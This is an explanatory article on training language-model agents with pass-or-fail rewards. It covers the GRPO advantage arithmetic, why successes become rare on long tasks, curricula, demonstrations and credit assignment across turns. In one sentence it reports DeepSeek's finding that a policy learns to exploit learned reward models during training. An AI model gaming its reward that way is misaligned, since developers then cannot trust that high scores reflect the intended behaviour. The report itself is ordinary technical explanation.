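# Pass-or-fail rewards in long agent tasks: credit assignment, step-level feedback and human judgement

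## How an agent learns from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward, for how well the attempt went. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. AI companies use this method on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and increasingly on language models that work as agents. These agents run commands, edit files, browse websites and read the results, sometimes taking hundreds of actions in a row.

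For many of these tasks, the only reward is a pass-or-fail check of the finished result. This check is easy to run and fairly objective, but it gives only one yes or no for a long piece of work. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some try to work out which steps produced the result, a problem called credit assignment, or add rewards along the way. Others get good results from the pass-or-fail check alone. For much useful work, such as writing a report or designing something, nobody knows how to write an automatic check.

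### A repair in 50 turns

In an invented example, a language model has to repair a software library that gives wrong answers for 29 February. In its first response, or turn, the model requests the bug report and receives the text. In the second it searches the project's files. It opens the faulty function at turn 12 and rewrites it at turn 30. It spends the remaining turns running the program and tidying up, then declares the work finished at turn 50. A test suite runs only after that. It is a set of small programs that compare the library's answers with the correct ones, and its result is either pass or fail.

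The language model in this example is the agent. Everything it acts on, such as the files and the command line, is the environment. A turn is one response from the agent plus the environment's output, and a trajectory is the full record of an attempt. The test suite is a verifier, a program that checks the result. It provides an outcome reward, which is a single score for the final result, in this case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

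The task also has a horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines this as the number of sequential decisions or interactions between the starting state and completion. On this definition, the horizon depends only on the task, so an agent that searches inefficiently for 90 turns before finding the faulty function does not lengthen the repair's horizon.

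Training changes the policy, which is the model treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the smallest action is the next token, a word or part of one. Because the model picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, eight attempts at the same repair will normally produce eight different trajectories. Some may pass while others fail, and all the learning described below depends on that variation.

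### The policy gradient

A policy of this kind has billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The usual way to adjust them is the policy gradient, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, boils down to one expression. With A for the score of an action, it reads:

**Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)**

The term π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights θ to make that action more likely. The update multiplies this direction by A. A positive A makes the action more likely, a negative A makes it less likely, and an A close to zero has almost no effect. The training procedure adds up the results over all the actions in a batch of attempts, changes the weights slightly (Δθ), and collects new attempts from the changed policy.

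The training procedure does not need a model of how a test suite or a file system behaves. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities the policy assigned to its own actions and the probabilities of the environment's replies. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights. This leaves a sum over the agent's own tokens. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the verifier can be any program that returns a number.

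The simplest choice for A would be the reward itself. With rewards of 1 and 0, though, this would raise the probability of every action in every passing attempt and ignore the failures. Training procedures therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect from the same starting point. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. Lambert's textbook shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. Noise is a particular problem with sparse rewards, which arrive rarely and, when they are pass-or-fail, take only the two extreme values.

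### Scoring attempts against one another

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, gets the baseline from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward from partway through an attempt. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed an alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less memory because it has no critic. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of those attempts is the baseline. Developers of open models have widely adopted GRPO. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the large laboratories, which have less need to save memory, to keep using their own versions of PPO.

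For attempt i in a group, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is:

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Suppose the agent attempts the calendar repair eight times and two attempts pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Dividing by it gives each passing attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58, so the two passes have the same total magnitude as the six failures.

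The division gives rare results more weight. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, and each of the seven failures would have received about −0.38. If seven had passed, each pass would have received about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for updating the policy.

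These numbers depend somewhat on convention. *OR Else* (2026), a paper proposing a different update rule, notes that the estimate varies with how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root, as statisticians often do for small samples, gives +1.62 and −0.54 in the example. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, writes GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25. A similar method compares each attempt with the average of the *other* seven, which gives +0.86 and −0.29. The same attempts count as good in every version. The version that divides by the standard deviation remains common, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses it with this kind of 0-or-1 reward from a verifier.

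GRPO computes one advantage per attempt and applies it to every token the agent wrote in that attempt. Suppose that in one of the six failed attempts, the agent found the right function at turn 12 but introduced a new mistake at turn 30. The tokens from both turns receive −0.58, as do those in the closing message at turn 50. In a passing attempt, the tokens from any detours and wasted searches receive +1.73, the same as those from the repair.

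In its original form, GRPO also averages over the tokens of each attempt, so a token in a long attempt carries less weight than a token in a short one. Each token in a failed attempt of 200,000 tokens is therefore penalized half as much as each token in a failed attempt of 100,000. *OR Else* describes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, whose developers attributed a tendency towards ever longer responses to this kind of bias. The correction changes how much whole attempts count relative to one another, but all the tokens within an attempt still receive the same number.

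### From human preferences to checks and agents

Pass-or-fail rewards are fairly recent in language-model training. Zhang divides the history into three overlapping phases. In the first, from 2022, the reward came from human preferences. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to imitate answers written by people. It then trained a separate reward model on people's comparisons between answers, and finally used PPO to raise the scores the reward model gave InstructGPT's answers. A typical response was a single turn of about 500 tokens.

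The second phase replaced the learned score with a check where one was available. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model on mathematics, programming and logic with rewards from simple rules. A mathematical answer had to match the known solution, and code had to pass a set of test cases. A second rule rewarded the required format. The company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that a policy learns to exploit them during large-scale training, but it kept preference scores for more general requests. Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts. The experimental version, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. During training, its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

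The third phase, which Zhang dates from 2024, applies the same idea to agents. The model acts over many turns, and the reward still usually comes at the end. The older sources of reward are still used. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, describes reinforcement learning that combines feedback on specific tasks, tool use in environments, and signals about human preferences and safety.

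*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces SemiAnalysis figures for how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share used for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, fell from 67% to 7%. The share used for reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and the 55% includes some work that is not reinforcement learning, so it is best read as an upper limit on reinforcement learning's share.

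Figures for individual models show the same trend. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many processor hours as pretraining. For Beam, which the company Reflection released in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many hours as pretraining and involved over 100 million attempts. Processor hours overstate the change somewhat, because much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent waiting for the model to produce its attempts, and the processors do less arithmetic per hour during that wait. Even so, the reward now influences a much larger part of what a model learns than it did two years ago.

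### How long the tasks are

The move to agents also stretched the distance between an action and its reward. Zhang's survey gives typical ranges for several well-known sets of test problems:

| Kind of task | Test set | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GSM8K | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 |
| Harder mathematics | MATH | 1 | 1,000–5,000 | 5–20 |
| Competition mathematics | AIME | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ | 20–100 |
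| Simulated household tasks and online shopping | ALFWorld, WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 |
| Tasks on realistic websites | WebArena | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 |
| Software repair | SWE-bench | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ | 20–100+ |
| Operating a desktop computer | OSWorld | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100+ |

The ranges are rough, and a "decision point" is a step of reasoning in the first three rows but a turn in the others. Even so, the ranges show that token count is a poor guide to the horizon. A competition problem can take as many tokens as a simulated shopping trip, or more, but the model writes its whole solution in one turn with no outside reply, while a shopping agent has to respond to what the shop returns after each click. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish a task's horizon from the amount of text a model can take in at once. Software that summarises or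 discards earlier turns can allow an agent to complete a very long task even when the model has room for only a small part of the record.

The invented 50-turn repair is near the middle of the range for software work. In one training set-up that Zhang cites, agents on SWE-bench averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens a turn. At that rate, the repair would use about 100,000 tokens, and GRPO would give every one of those tokens that the agent wrote the same advantage, based on the test suite's single pass-or-fail result.

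## Why successes become rare as tasks get longer

A pass-or-fail reward can only reinforce successes that happen, and on long tasks an agent may almost never succeed even if it handles single steps well. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent of one another, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of passing a task of n steps is then 0.95ⁿ:

| Steps | Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure |
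|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% |

The last column matters because GRPO learns by comparing attempts. If each attempt passes with probability p, all G attempts in a group pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) adds these to get the chance of a uniform group, in which every attempt receives the same reward. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so it provides no training signal. At 100 steps, about 19 in 20 groups are uniform, and nearly all of those contain only failures.

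GRPO treats these failed attempts identically, even if one was a single mistake away from passing and another never found the right file. In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that methods which compare single steps across attempts have the same problem, because every step of a failed attempt gets the same reward of zero. They also model a task in which the agent must choose correctly at each of H steps, with probability ε of doing so at each one. If the policy does not change before the first success, the expected number of groups of K attempts needed to reach it is at least ε^(−H)/K. With even odds at each of 20 steps and groups of eight, this is more than 131,000 groups. Each extra step doubles that number, while doubling the group size can at best halve it.

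By the same arithmetic, small improvements in per-step reliability can greatly raise the pass rate. An agent with 99% reliability per step passes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and 97% of its groups of eight attempts contain both a pass and a failure. Training can therefore speed up sharply once an agent starts to succeed, and most of the difficulty is in reaching that point.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

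Real agents can often undo their errors. In the calendar repair, an agent that breaks something at turn 30 may run the program at turn 35, see the error and correct it. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's work at a command line, then ran them eight times on each task in a test set called Terminal-Bench. The version that solved the most tasks succeeded in 111 attempts. In 82 of these, the agent ran into the failure that the researchers were looking for, diagnosed it and recovered. A calculation that treats every error as final would count all 82 as failures. For agents that can see the consequences of their actions, the 95% in the table is better read as the chance of getting through a step without making an error that the agent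 never repairs.

The simple model can also be too optimistic, because a long task may require the agent to remember what it has established and use the right value at the right moment, which no single step requires. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) isolated this ability by chaining school mathematics problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem. In one chain, a girl's babysitting pay sets the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the length of a letter.

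Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct solved 82.79% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains and 56.75% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06% and 20.07%. In one failed attempt, the model correctly worked out that a man had paid $20 for popsicles and ice cream. The next problem needed that 20 as a number of gallons of root beer, but the model divided it by four for no good reason and used 5 instead. Some of the drop may occur because inserting a new number into a problem can make the problem itself harder.

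Motwani and colleagues describe the chance of still being correct after step j as

**sⱼ = p · σⱼ · sⱼ₋₁**

where p is the reliability on a single problem and σⱼ is the extra reliability needed to carry the work correctly into step j. Independent errors would make every σⱼ equal to 1. The accuracy on two-problem chains implies a σ₂ of only about 0.51, so in this model the link between two problems caused more failures than either problem did.

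### Training on chains of school problems

In their main experiment, Motwani and colleagues tested ways to train the missing skill when only the final answer is rewarded. They used Dr. GRPO, with 16 attempts at each chain. Their curriculum, a sequence of training tasks of increasing difficulty, began with single problems and moved up to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 training steps at each length. They compared this with three alternatives that used the same amount of computing power: single problems only, a random mixture of all five lengths, and five-problem chains only. The table gives the percentage of new chains that each version solved.

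| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 |
| Single problems only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Curriculum up to five | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 |

Training only on the longest chains, those of five problems, improved accuracy on chains of two but lowered it on chains of five. Training on single problems improved accuracy on them and changed little else. With the curriculum, accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.57% to 9.82%.

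Most of that rise came before the model had trained on any five-problem chains. After the stage with chains of four, accuracy at length five was 9.23%. If all the chains were equally hard, this would raise the share of groups of 16 with both passes and failures from about 44% to 79%, so each stage made the model succeed often enough to learn from the next.

The model also improved on chains longer than any it had trained on, solving 2.22% of eight-problem chains, where the untrained model had solved none. To check whether training had only made existing abilities more reliable, Motwani and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts per chain. On chains of six to eight problems, the model trained by curriculum still did clearly better than the untrained model, while a model trained on ordinary single problems did about as well as the untrained one. They take this as evidence that the curriculum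 taught the model new skills.

Some of the improvement transferred to other material. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 5.10% to 10.52%, compared with 6.88% after ordinary training on single problems. Other models also improved. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 26.00% to 31.40% on chains of four harder problems, though ordinary training brought it to 29.00%. A small Llama model rose from 1.34% to 6.70% on chains of four school problems.

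The study is limited evidence about agents. Its model wrote each solution in a single turn, with no tools and no replies from an environment, and even after the full curriculum it failed nine out of ten chains of five. A shortage of successes should leave a model roughly where it started, but training on the random mixture destroyed an ability the model already had. Something other than rare rewards must have gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence about how well a curriculum compares with varied tasks.

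### Why a curriculum can need far fewer attempts

*H1* also contains a proof about a simplified version of this training. The agent must get H steps right in order, and step j succeeds with probability qⱼ = p · σⱼ if all earlier steps were correct. The chance of a reward, s_H, is the product of all the q's. If each q starts between fixed limits below 1, s_H shrinks exponentially as H grows.

The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is the size of the average gradient relative to its random variation. For a batch of N attempts on a long task, Motwani and colleagues show that this ratio is proportional to N · s_H, the expected number of successes in the batch. To keep the ratio constant as tasks get longer, N has to grow in proportion to 1/s_H, which means exponentially. Even without noise, the improvement from one update shrinks with the square of s_H.

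A curriculum avoids this by training step k only once the earlier steps work. The agent moves on when the reliability of step k reaches 1 − ε, with ε small enough for the whole chain of H steps to succeed at some target rate c. This requires (1 − ε)^H to be at least c, so ε is roughly −ln(c)/H. By the end of each stage, failures are rare and informative, and a batch needs around 1/ε attempts to contain enough of them. The batch size therefore grows only in proportion to H, and the total number of attempts grows no faster than a fixed power of H. Under the same analysis, a reward for every correct step would give the same scaling.

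For an agent that should complete 100 steps half the time, ε is about 0.007, and each stage of the curriculum needs batches of about 144 attempts, ignoring constant factors. Training directly on the full task would need batches of about five billion attempts if the agent starts with 80% reliability per step. If it starts with 95%, batches of about 169 would be enough, although each update would still achieve much less than under the curriculum. The exponential gap therefore shrinks sharply as the agent's starting reliability per step rises.

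The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent never recovers from an error and never forgets earlier stages, and that the gradient for a step does not fade too quickly as the step nears its target. It also assumes that the skill of carrying work into step j has its own parameters, which practice on shorter chains cannot improve. This last assumption looks doubtful because real language models share their weights across everything they do, but the experiment roughly fits it. Accuracy at length five was 0.53 times the accuracy at length four before training, 0.51 times after the stage with chains of four, and 0.52 times after the full curriculum. The model got further because it made fewer mistakes early in the chain, while the step from four to five problems stayed about as hard. The proof also predicts that training on a random mixture of lengths should take about H times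 as long as a curriculum but do no harm, whereas in the experiment it led to collapse.

### At most one bit per attempt

A related argument counts the information in a reward. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford points out that a pass-or-fail result gives a model at most one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. It gives the full bit only when the model passes half the time. A result that the model's record makes easy to predict contains less, according to the standard formula:

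**information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

For the agent with 95% reliability, this comes to 0.97 bits per attempt at 10 steps, 0.39 at 50 steps and 0.05 at 100 steps. The attempts also become longer and more expensive.

Ord compares this with pretraining, where the model learns from every token what it should have predicted. He estimates that it can learn at most about 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a mathematical solution of more than 10,000 tokens gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that an agent might produce a million tokens and so learn from less than one bit of information in total. On these figures, reinforcement learning on the longest tasks provides about a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation.

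Ord stresses that these are ceilings, and a higher ceiling does not guarantee that a model learns more. A reward with several levels could contain more than one bit. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of what pretraining teaches is trivia, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord accepts that the argument may therefore carry "a lot less weight" than it first seems to. He guesses that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill at the trained tasks and less of the breadth that came from pretraining.

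A blog essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), notes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten updates, which would be puzzling if only the number of bits mattered. It speculates that the few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the information in pretraining is noise for that purpose. In support, it points out that training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts gives far more information per attempt but works less well. The essay still accepts a point from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had also argued that reinforcement learning gives little information per sample, that a model must succeed at a reasonable rate before it can learn this way. Developers therefore first train models further on text that resembles an agent's work.

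Patel later suggested, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), that learning so little from each sample may be a good thing, since the model changes only as much as the result requires and keeps the rest of what it knows. Experiments in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) support this. When reinforcement learning and training on example answers reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier abilities significantly better. How much a model forgot depended on how far its output probabilities on the new task had moved from their original values. This makes the limited information less worrying, but it does not make successes more frequent.

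Ord's follow-up paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, linked the argument to measured results. Ord estimated from charts published by OpenAI that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more when it answers. He expected the easy gains from this kind of training to end soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the estimate depends on slopes read from a handful of points, and that better algorithms and training tasks had probably improved the returns since then. The large laboratories have kept raising reinforcement learning's share of their computing power, so they evidently still find it worthwhile.

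### Choosing tasks with mixed results

Several remedies keep the pass-or-fail reward and change which attempts the agent makes, or which ones count. The simplest is to make the groups larger. For an agent that passes 0.6% of the time, going from 8 attempts to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 5% to 32%. But each group then takes eight times as many attempts, so the number of mixed groups per attempt falls slightly.

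Another common remedy is to replace uniform groups with groups from other tasks. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, uses a version of this from a method called DAPO. For each group needed, the training program draws 12 candidate tasks, makes 16 attempts at each, and keeps only groups with differing results. This avoids computing updates from groups that would contribute nothing, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the attempts have already been run by then. On long agent tasks, those attempts can take hours. At a success rate of 0.6%, about 9% of groups of 16 would be mixed, so 12 candidates would yield about one usable group from 192 attempts.

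Some filters try to avoid this extra work by predicting which groups will be uniform. *Selective Rollout* describes one, GRESO, that relies on how consistent a task's results were in earlier passes through the training data, though its developers tested it on mathematical problems rather than agent tasks. Which filter works best is unclear. According to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, earlier comparisons did not vary the balance between tasks per update and attempts per task, and both this balance and the learning rate can change which method looks better. The same paper states that no filter can create a gradient on a task the agent never solves. Filtering moves effort towards tasks of medium difficulty, and the agent can learn from the hardest ones only if it later improves enough to solve them sometimes.

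### Lengthening attempts in stages

Real tasks are rarely simple chains that a developer can shorten, so length curricula for agents usually limit the number of turns instead. An agent that reaches the limit without finishing scores zero. A tight limit can still help, because agents with generous limits early in training tend to waste them. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training with a large limit "quickly collapses", and other work in which a fixed limit of 30 steps on web tasks gave worse results than a shorter one. Developers responded with schedules that raise the limit during training.

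Zhang and colleagues tested these limits on AppWorld, where an agent works through everyday tasks in simulated apps, and on BFCL, a test of tool use. As the limit increased, success rates rose and then levelled off at a point that depended on the task, while attempts kept using more computation. Their own method gradually moves the limit towards the length within which 90% of the agent's recent successful attempts finished, plus a fixed margin. On AppWorld, the limit settled within the range where more turns no longer helped, whether training started with a limit of 10 turns or 50. The method achieved the best success rates with models of two sizes and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

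A limit can also be too tight for the agent to succeed at all. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) trained an agent to answer questions through long web searches, using a reward that graded answer quality on several levels. The agent produced a valid final answer in only 67% of cases when it had room for 64,000 tokens, but in 99.9% when it had 128,000, and training was more stable with the larger limit. *KLong* (2026) limits time instead of turns. Its tasks can take more than 12 hours, so the agent first learns from demonstrations and then trains by reinforcement learning under time limits that rise in stages.

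Another kind of curriculum brings the agent closer to the reward by starting it partway through a task. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) starts the agent near the end of a successful reference attempt, then moves the starting point backward as the agent learns. By the arithmetic above, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time passes a 100-step task 60% of the time if it starts 10 steps from the end, compared with 0.6% if it starts at the beginning. But the developer needs a successful attempt to start from and an environment that can return to a saved state.

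### Starting from demonstrations

An agent that almost never succeeds can first learn to imitate successful attempts by people or by a stronger model, and then start reinforcement learning. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and on research questions that require repeated searching (BrowseComp-Plus). The software attempts averaged about 84 turns for one of the two models. Each method used the same 3,200 training tasks per area, and a much larger model supplied the demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

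| Training | Qwen3-8B, software | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, software | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| GRPO only | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
| Demonstrations only | 21.5 | 24.2 | 57.9 | 48.2 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |

On the software tasks, the weaker model gained more than twice as much from demonstrations as from GRPO. The stronger model, which already solved about half of those tasks, gained about the same amount from each. This is expected, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, and a model that solves half its tasks produces plenty of them. Combining the methods improved the stronger model's score by only 1.5 points over GRPO alone, which is within the variation between runs. The combination also used more computing power, so the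 comparison is not quite equal.

Longer demonstrations do not always train better agents. In the command-line experiments by Dang and colleagues, an agent trained on the first 12,000 tokens of each demonstration solved 29 tasks at least once in eight attempts, while one trained on the first 16,000 tokens solved 26 and took considerably longer to train. Agents trained on the longer versions also tended to keep working after further work had stopped being useful.

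Hou and colleagues' method, SPLICE, uses the larger model only when every attempt in a group fails. The larger model picks a point in one of the failed attempts and writes several short continuations from there. The agent then tries three times to finish the task from the end of each continuation. If any of these attempts pass, the agent learns to imitate the continuation that led to them, with more weight on continuations that led to more passes. SPLICE gave the best result in all four comparisons, 1.3 to 2.6 points above demonstrations followed by GRPO, but it needs a model that is better at the task than the agent. On a set of software tasks that the agent had failed at the start, it could solve 8.1% after GRPO alone and 18.9% after SPLICE.

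## Why one final result says little about single steps

Even when a group contains both passes and failures, the rewards in GRPO show only which attempts went better. *ProCAP* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, points out that GRPO therefore rewards harmful turns in successful attempts and penalizes useful turns in failed ones. Measuring these errors requires a definition of how much credit or blame a single turn should get.

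### Defining credit

The credit of an action is the expected final reward if the agent takes it, minus the expected final reward from the same state when the agent chooses as it usually does:

**credit(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)**

Q(s, a) is the average final reward over all the ways an attempt could continue after action a in state s, with the current policy making every later choice. V(s) is the average before the agent chooses an action, so it weights each action's Q by the probability of that action. Textbooks call the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of action a. GRPO's advantage is a rough estimate of it from a single attempt.

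Suppose that in the 50-turn calendar repair, only the agent's choice at turn 3 affects the result, and the rest is luck. At that turn, the agent is equally likely to search the date-handling code, which is right, or the display code, which is wrong. Attempts pass 60% of the time after the right choice and 10% of the time after the wrong one. The expected reward before turn 3 is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The right choice gets a credit of 0.6 − 0.35 = +0.25, the wrong choice gets 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25, and the other 49 turns get zero.

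GRPO without the division by the standard deviation subtracts the average reward, here 0.35, from each attempt's result. All 50 turns of a passing attempt receive +0.65 and all 50 turns of a failed attempt receive −0.35:

| | Right choice at turn 3 | Wrong choice at turn 3 | Any other turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| True credit | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| GRPO's number if the attempt passes | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
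| GRPO's number if the attempt fails | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Chance that the attempt passes | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| GRPO's average over many attempts | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

About 31% of the failed attempts contain the right choice at turn 3, and GRPO penalizes it in all of them.

An action's credit depends on the agent's policy. If training raises the probability of the right choice to 90%, the expected reward rises to 0.55, so the right choice then has a credit of only +0.05 and the wrong one has −0.45. Credit also depends on what the action is compared with. The right choice has a credit of +0.5 if it is compared with the other option instead of the agent's usual mix of the two. Zhang therefore asks researchers to state the alternative, the policy that finishes the attempt, and the check that scores it.

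### Right on average, noisy in practice

In this example, GRPO's numbers match the true credits when averaged over all attempts (last row of the table). They can still be wrong at a particular point in an attempt. After the right choice at turn 3, for instance, any action at turn 4 averages 0.6 − 0.35 = +0.25, although its true credit is zero. But every option there receives the same extra 0.25, so on average the extra doesn't make any of them more likely. For this version of GRPO, the average update therefore points in the same direction as it would with the true credits, whatever the task. (In a group of eight, all these averages shrink by an eighth because each attempt's own result is part of the baseline, but their proportions stay the same.) With enough attempts, the agent will learn the right choice at turn 3 even if no one identifies that turn as the one that matters.

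Eight attempts are usually not enough to identify the choice that matters. Suppose each of the other 49 turns also offers two equally likely options, and that the choice between them doesn't affect the result. In a group of eight where the agent took each option four times, the update shifts a choice in proportion to the gap between the two options' pass rates. This gap averages 50 percentage points at turn 3 and zero at any other turn, but luck produces a gap of 50 points or more there about 26% of the time. So in a typical group, about 13 of the 49 irrelevant choices move at least as far as the choice at turn 3 does on average. With 80 attempts instead of eight, a gap that large would almost never arise by luck.

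If each of these choices has its own adjustable number in the model, training has to average about 180 attempts before the random part of the combined update shrinks to the size of the useful part. If the task were only turn 3, three attempts would be enough. Replacing GRPO's numbers with the true credits would make every attempt produce exactly the right update in this example.

Zhang rejects any universal rule that noise grows in proportion to the number of turns, because it also depends on the baseline, the mix of attempts and how the updates for different actions vary together. In a real language model, turns share the same weights, so their random updates can partly cancel or reinforce each other. The survey is not entirely consistent on this point, since an earlier passage says that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse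 than for a single answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a much smaller difference on real software tasks in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. They trained an agent on repairs of up to 50 turns. At up to four turns per attempt, they replaced GRPO's advantage with one based on comparing the actual attempt with a second attempt that took a different action at that turn. The new advantages had about twice the signal-to-noise ratio of GRPO's. Better credit assignment might achieve more, since each comparison used only one extra attempt and was itself noisy. The measurement covers only the advantages, not the rest of the update.

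### How many choices are decisive

The example assumes that one turn in 50 decides everything. The idea that some choices matter far more than others predates language-model agents. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the extreme case of a state where the agent cannot influence the reward because only one action is available.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. In one example, the agent has to find where the husband of the writer Ruth Scurr graduated. It finds that she was married to the political theorist John Dunn, searches for his education, opens the Wikipedia page and reads that he studied at King's College, Cambridge. Following a different John Dunn would probably have led to a wrong answer, but a slightly different search phrase might have led to the same page.

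The researchers took 70 such questions, which gave 294 states. At each state they drew several alternative actions from the policy, then let the agent continue with its most likely output at every later step, so that only the one choice varied. They measured how much the choice mattered by the standard deviation of the final reward. In more than half of the states, changing the action had almost no effect. In about 10%, the standard deviation exceeded 0.4; an even split between passes and failures would give 0.5.

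These attempts averaged only about four states each, so the study cannot show how rare decisive choices are in a 50-turn repair. It also measures only the effect of alternatives the agent itself might have chosen. If the agent never considers the right action, its choice will look unimportant even if a better agent could have saved the attempt at that point. The agent tended to be less certain what to do in the decisive states, which makes them easier to find without running every alternative.

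### What makes agents harder than single answers

When a model solves a mathematical problem in one turn, a researcher can cut the solution at any point, let the model finish it many times and count the correct endings. This gives a fair estimate of V at that point. Zhang lists six conditions that make such an analysis harder, and counts how many of 42 published credit-assignment methods respond to each:

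| Condition | Example in the repair | Methods responding |
|---|---|---|
| The same text can lead to different replies | A package download works in one attempt and times out in another | 24 |
| The agent sees only part of the environment | An outdated file that no command has displayed | 10 |
| Nobody can repeat a step exactly | The files and running programs have changed since turn 3 | 19 |
| Actions differ in kind | A search, an edit and a closing message | 20 |
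| Intermediate steps are hard to check | Whether reading a certain file was useful | 32 |
| Several agents affect one another | A second agent edits code on the advice of the first | 7 |

The counts show where researchers have put their effort, not how common each condition is. Most of the methods address steps that are hard to check. A program or a reader can often verify a line of algebra in isolation, but the value of a search query depends on what the search returns, and the value of opening a file depends on what the agent later does with the contents. Process reward models, which learn to score single steps, are therefore harder to build for agents than for mathematics.

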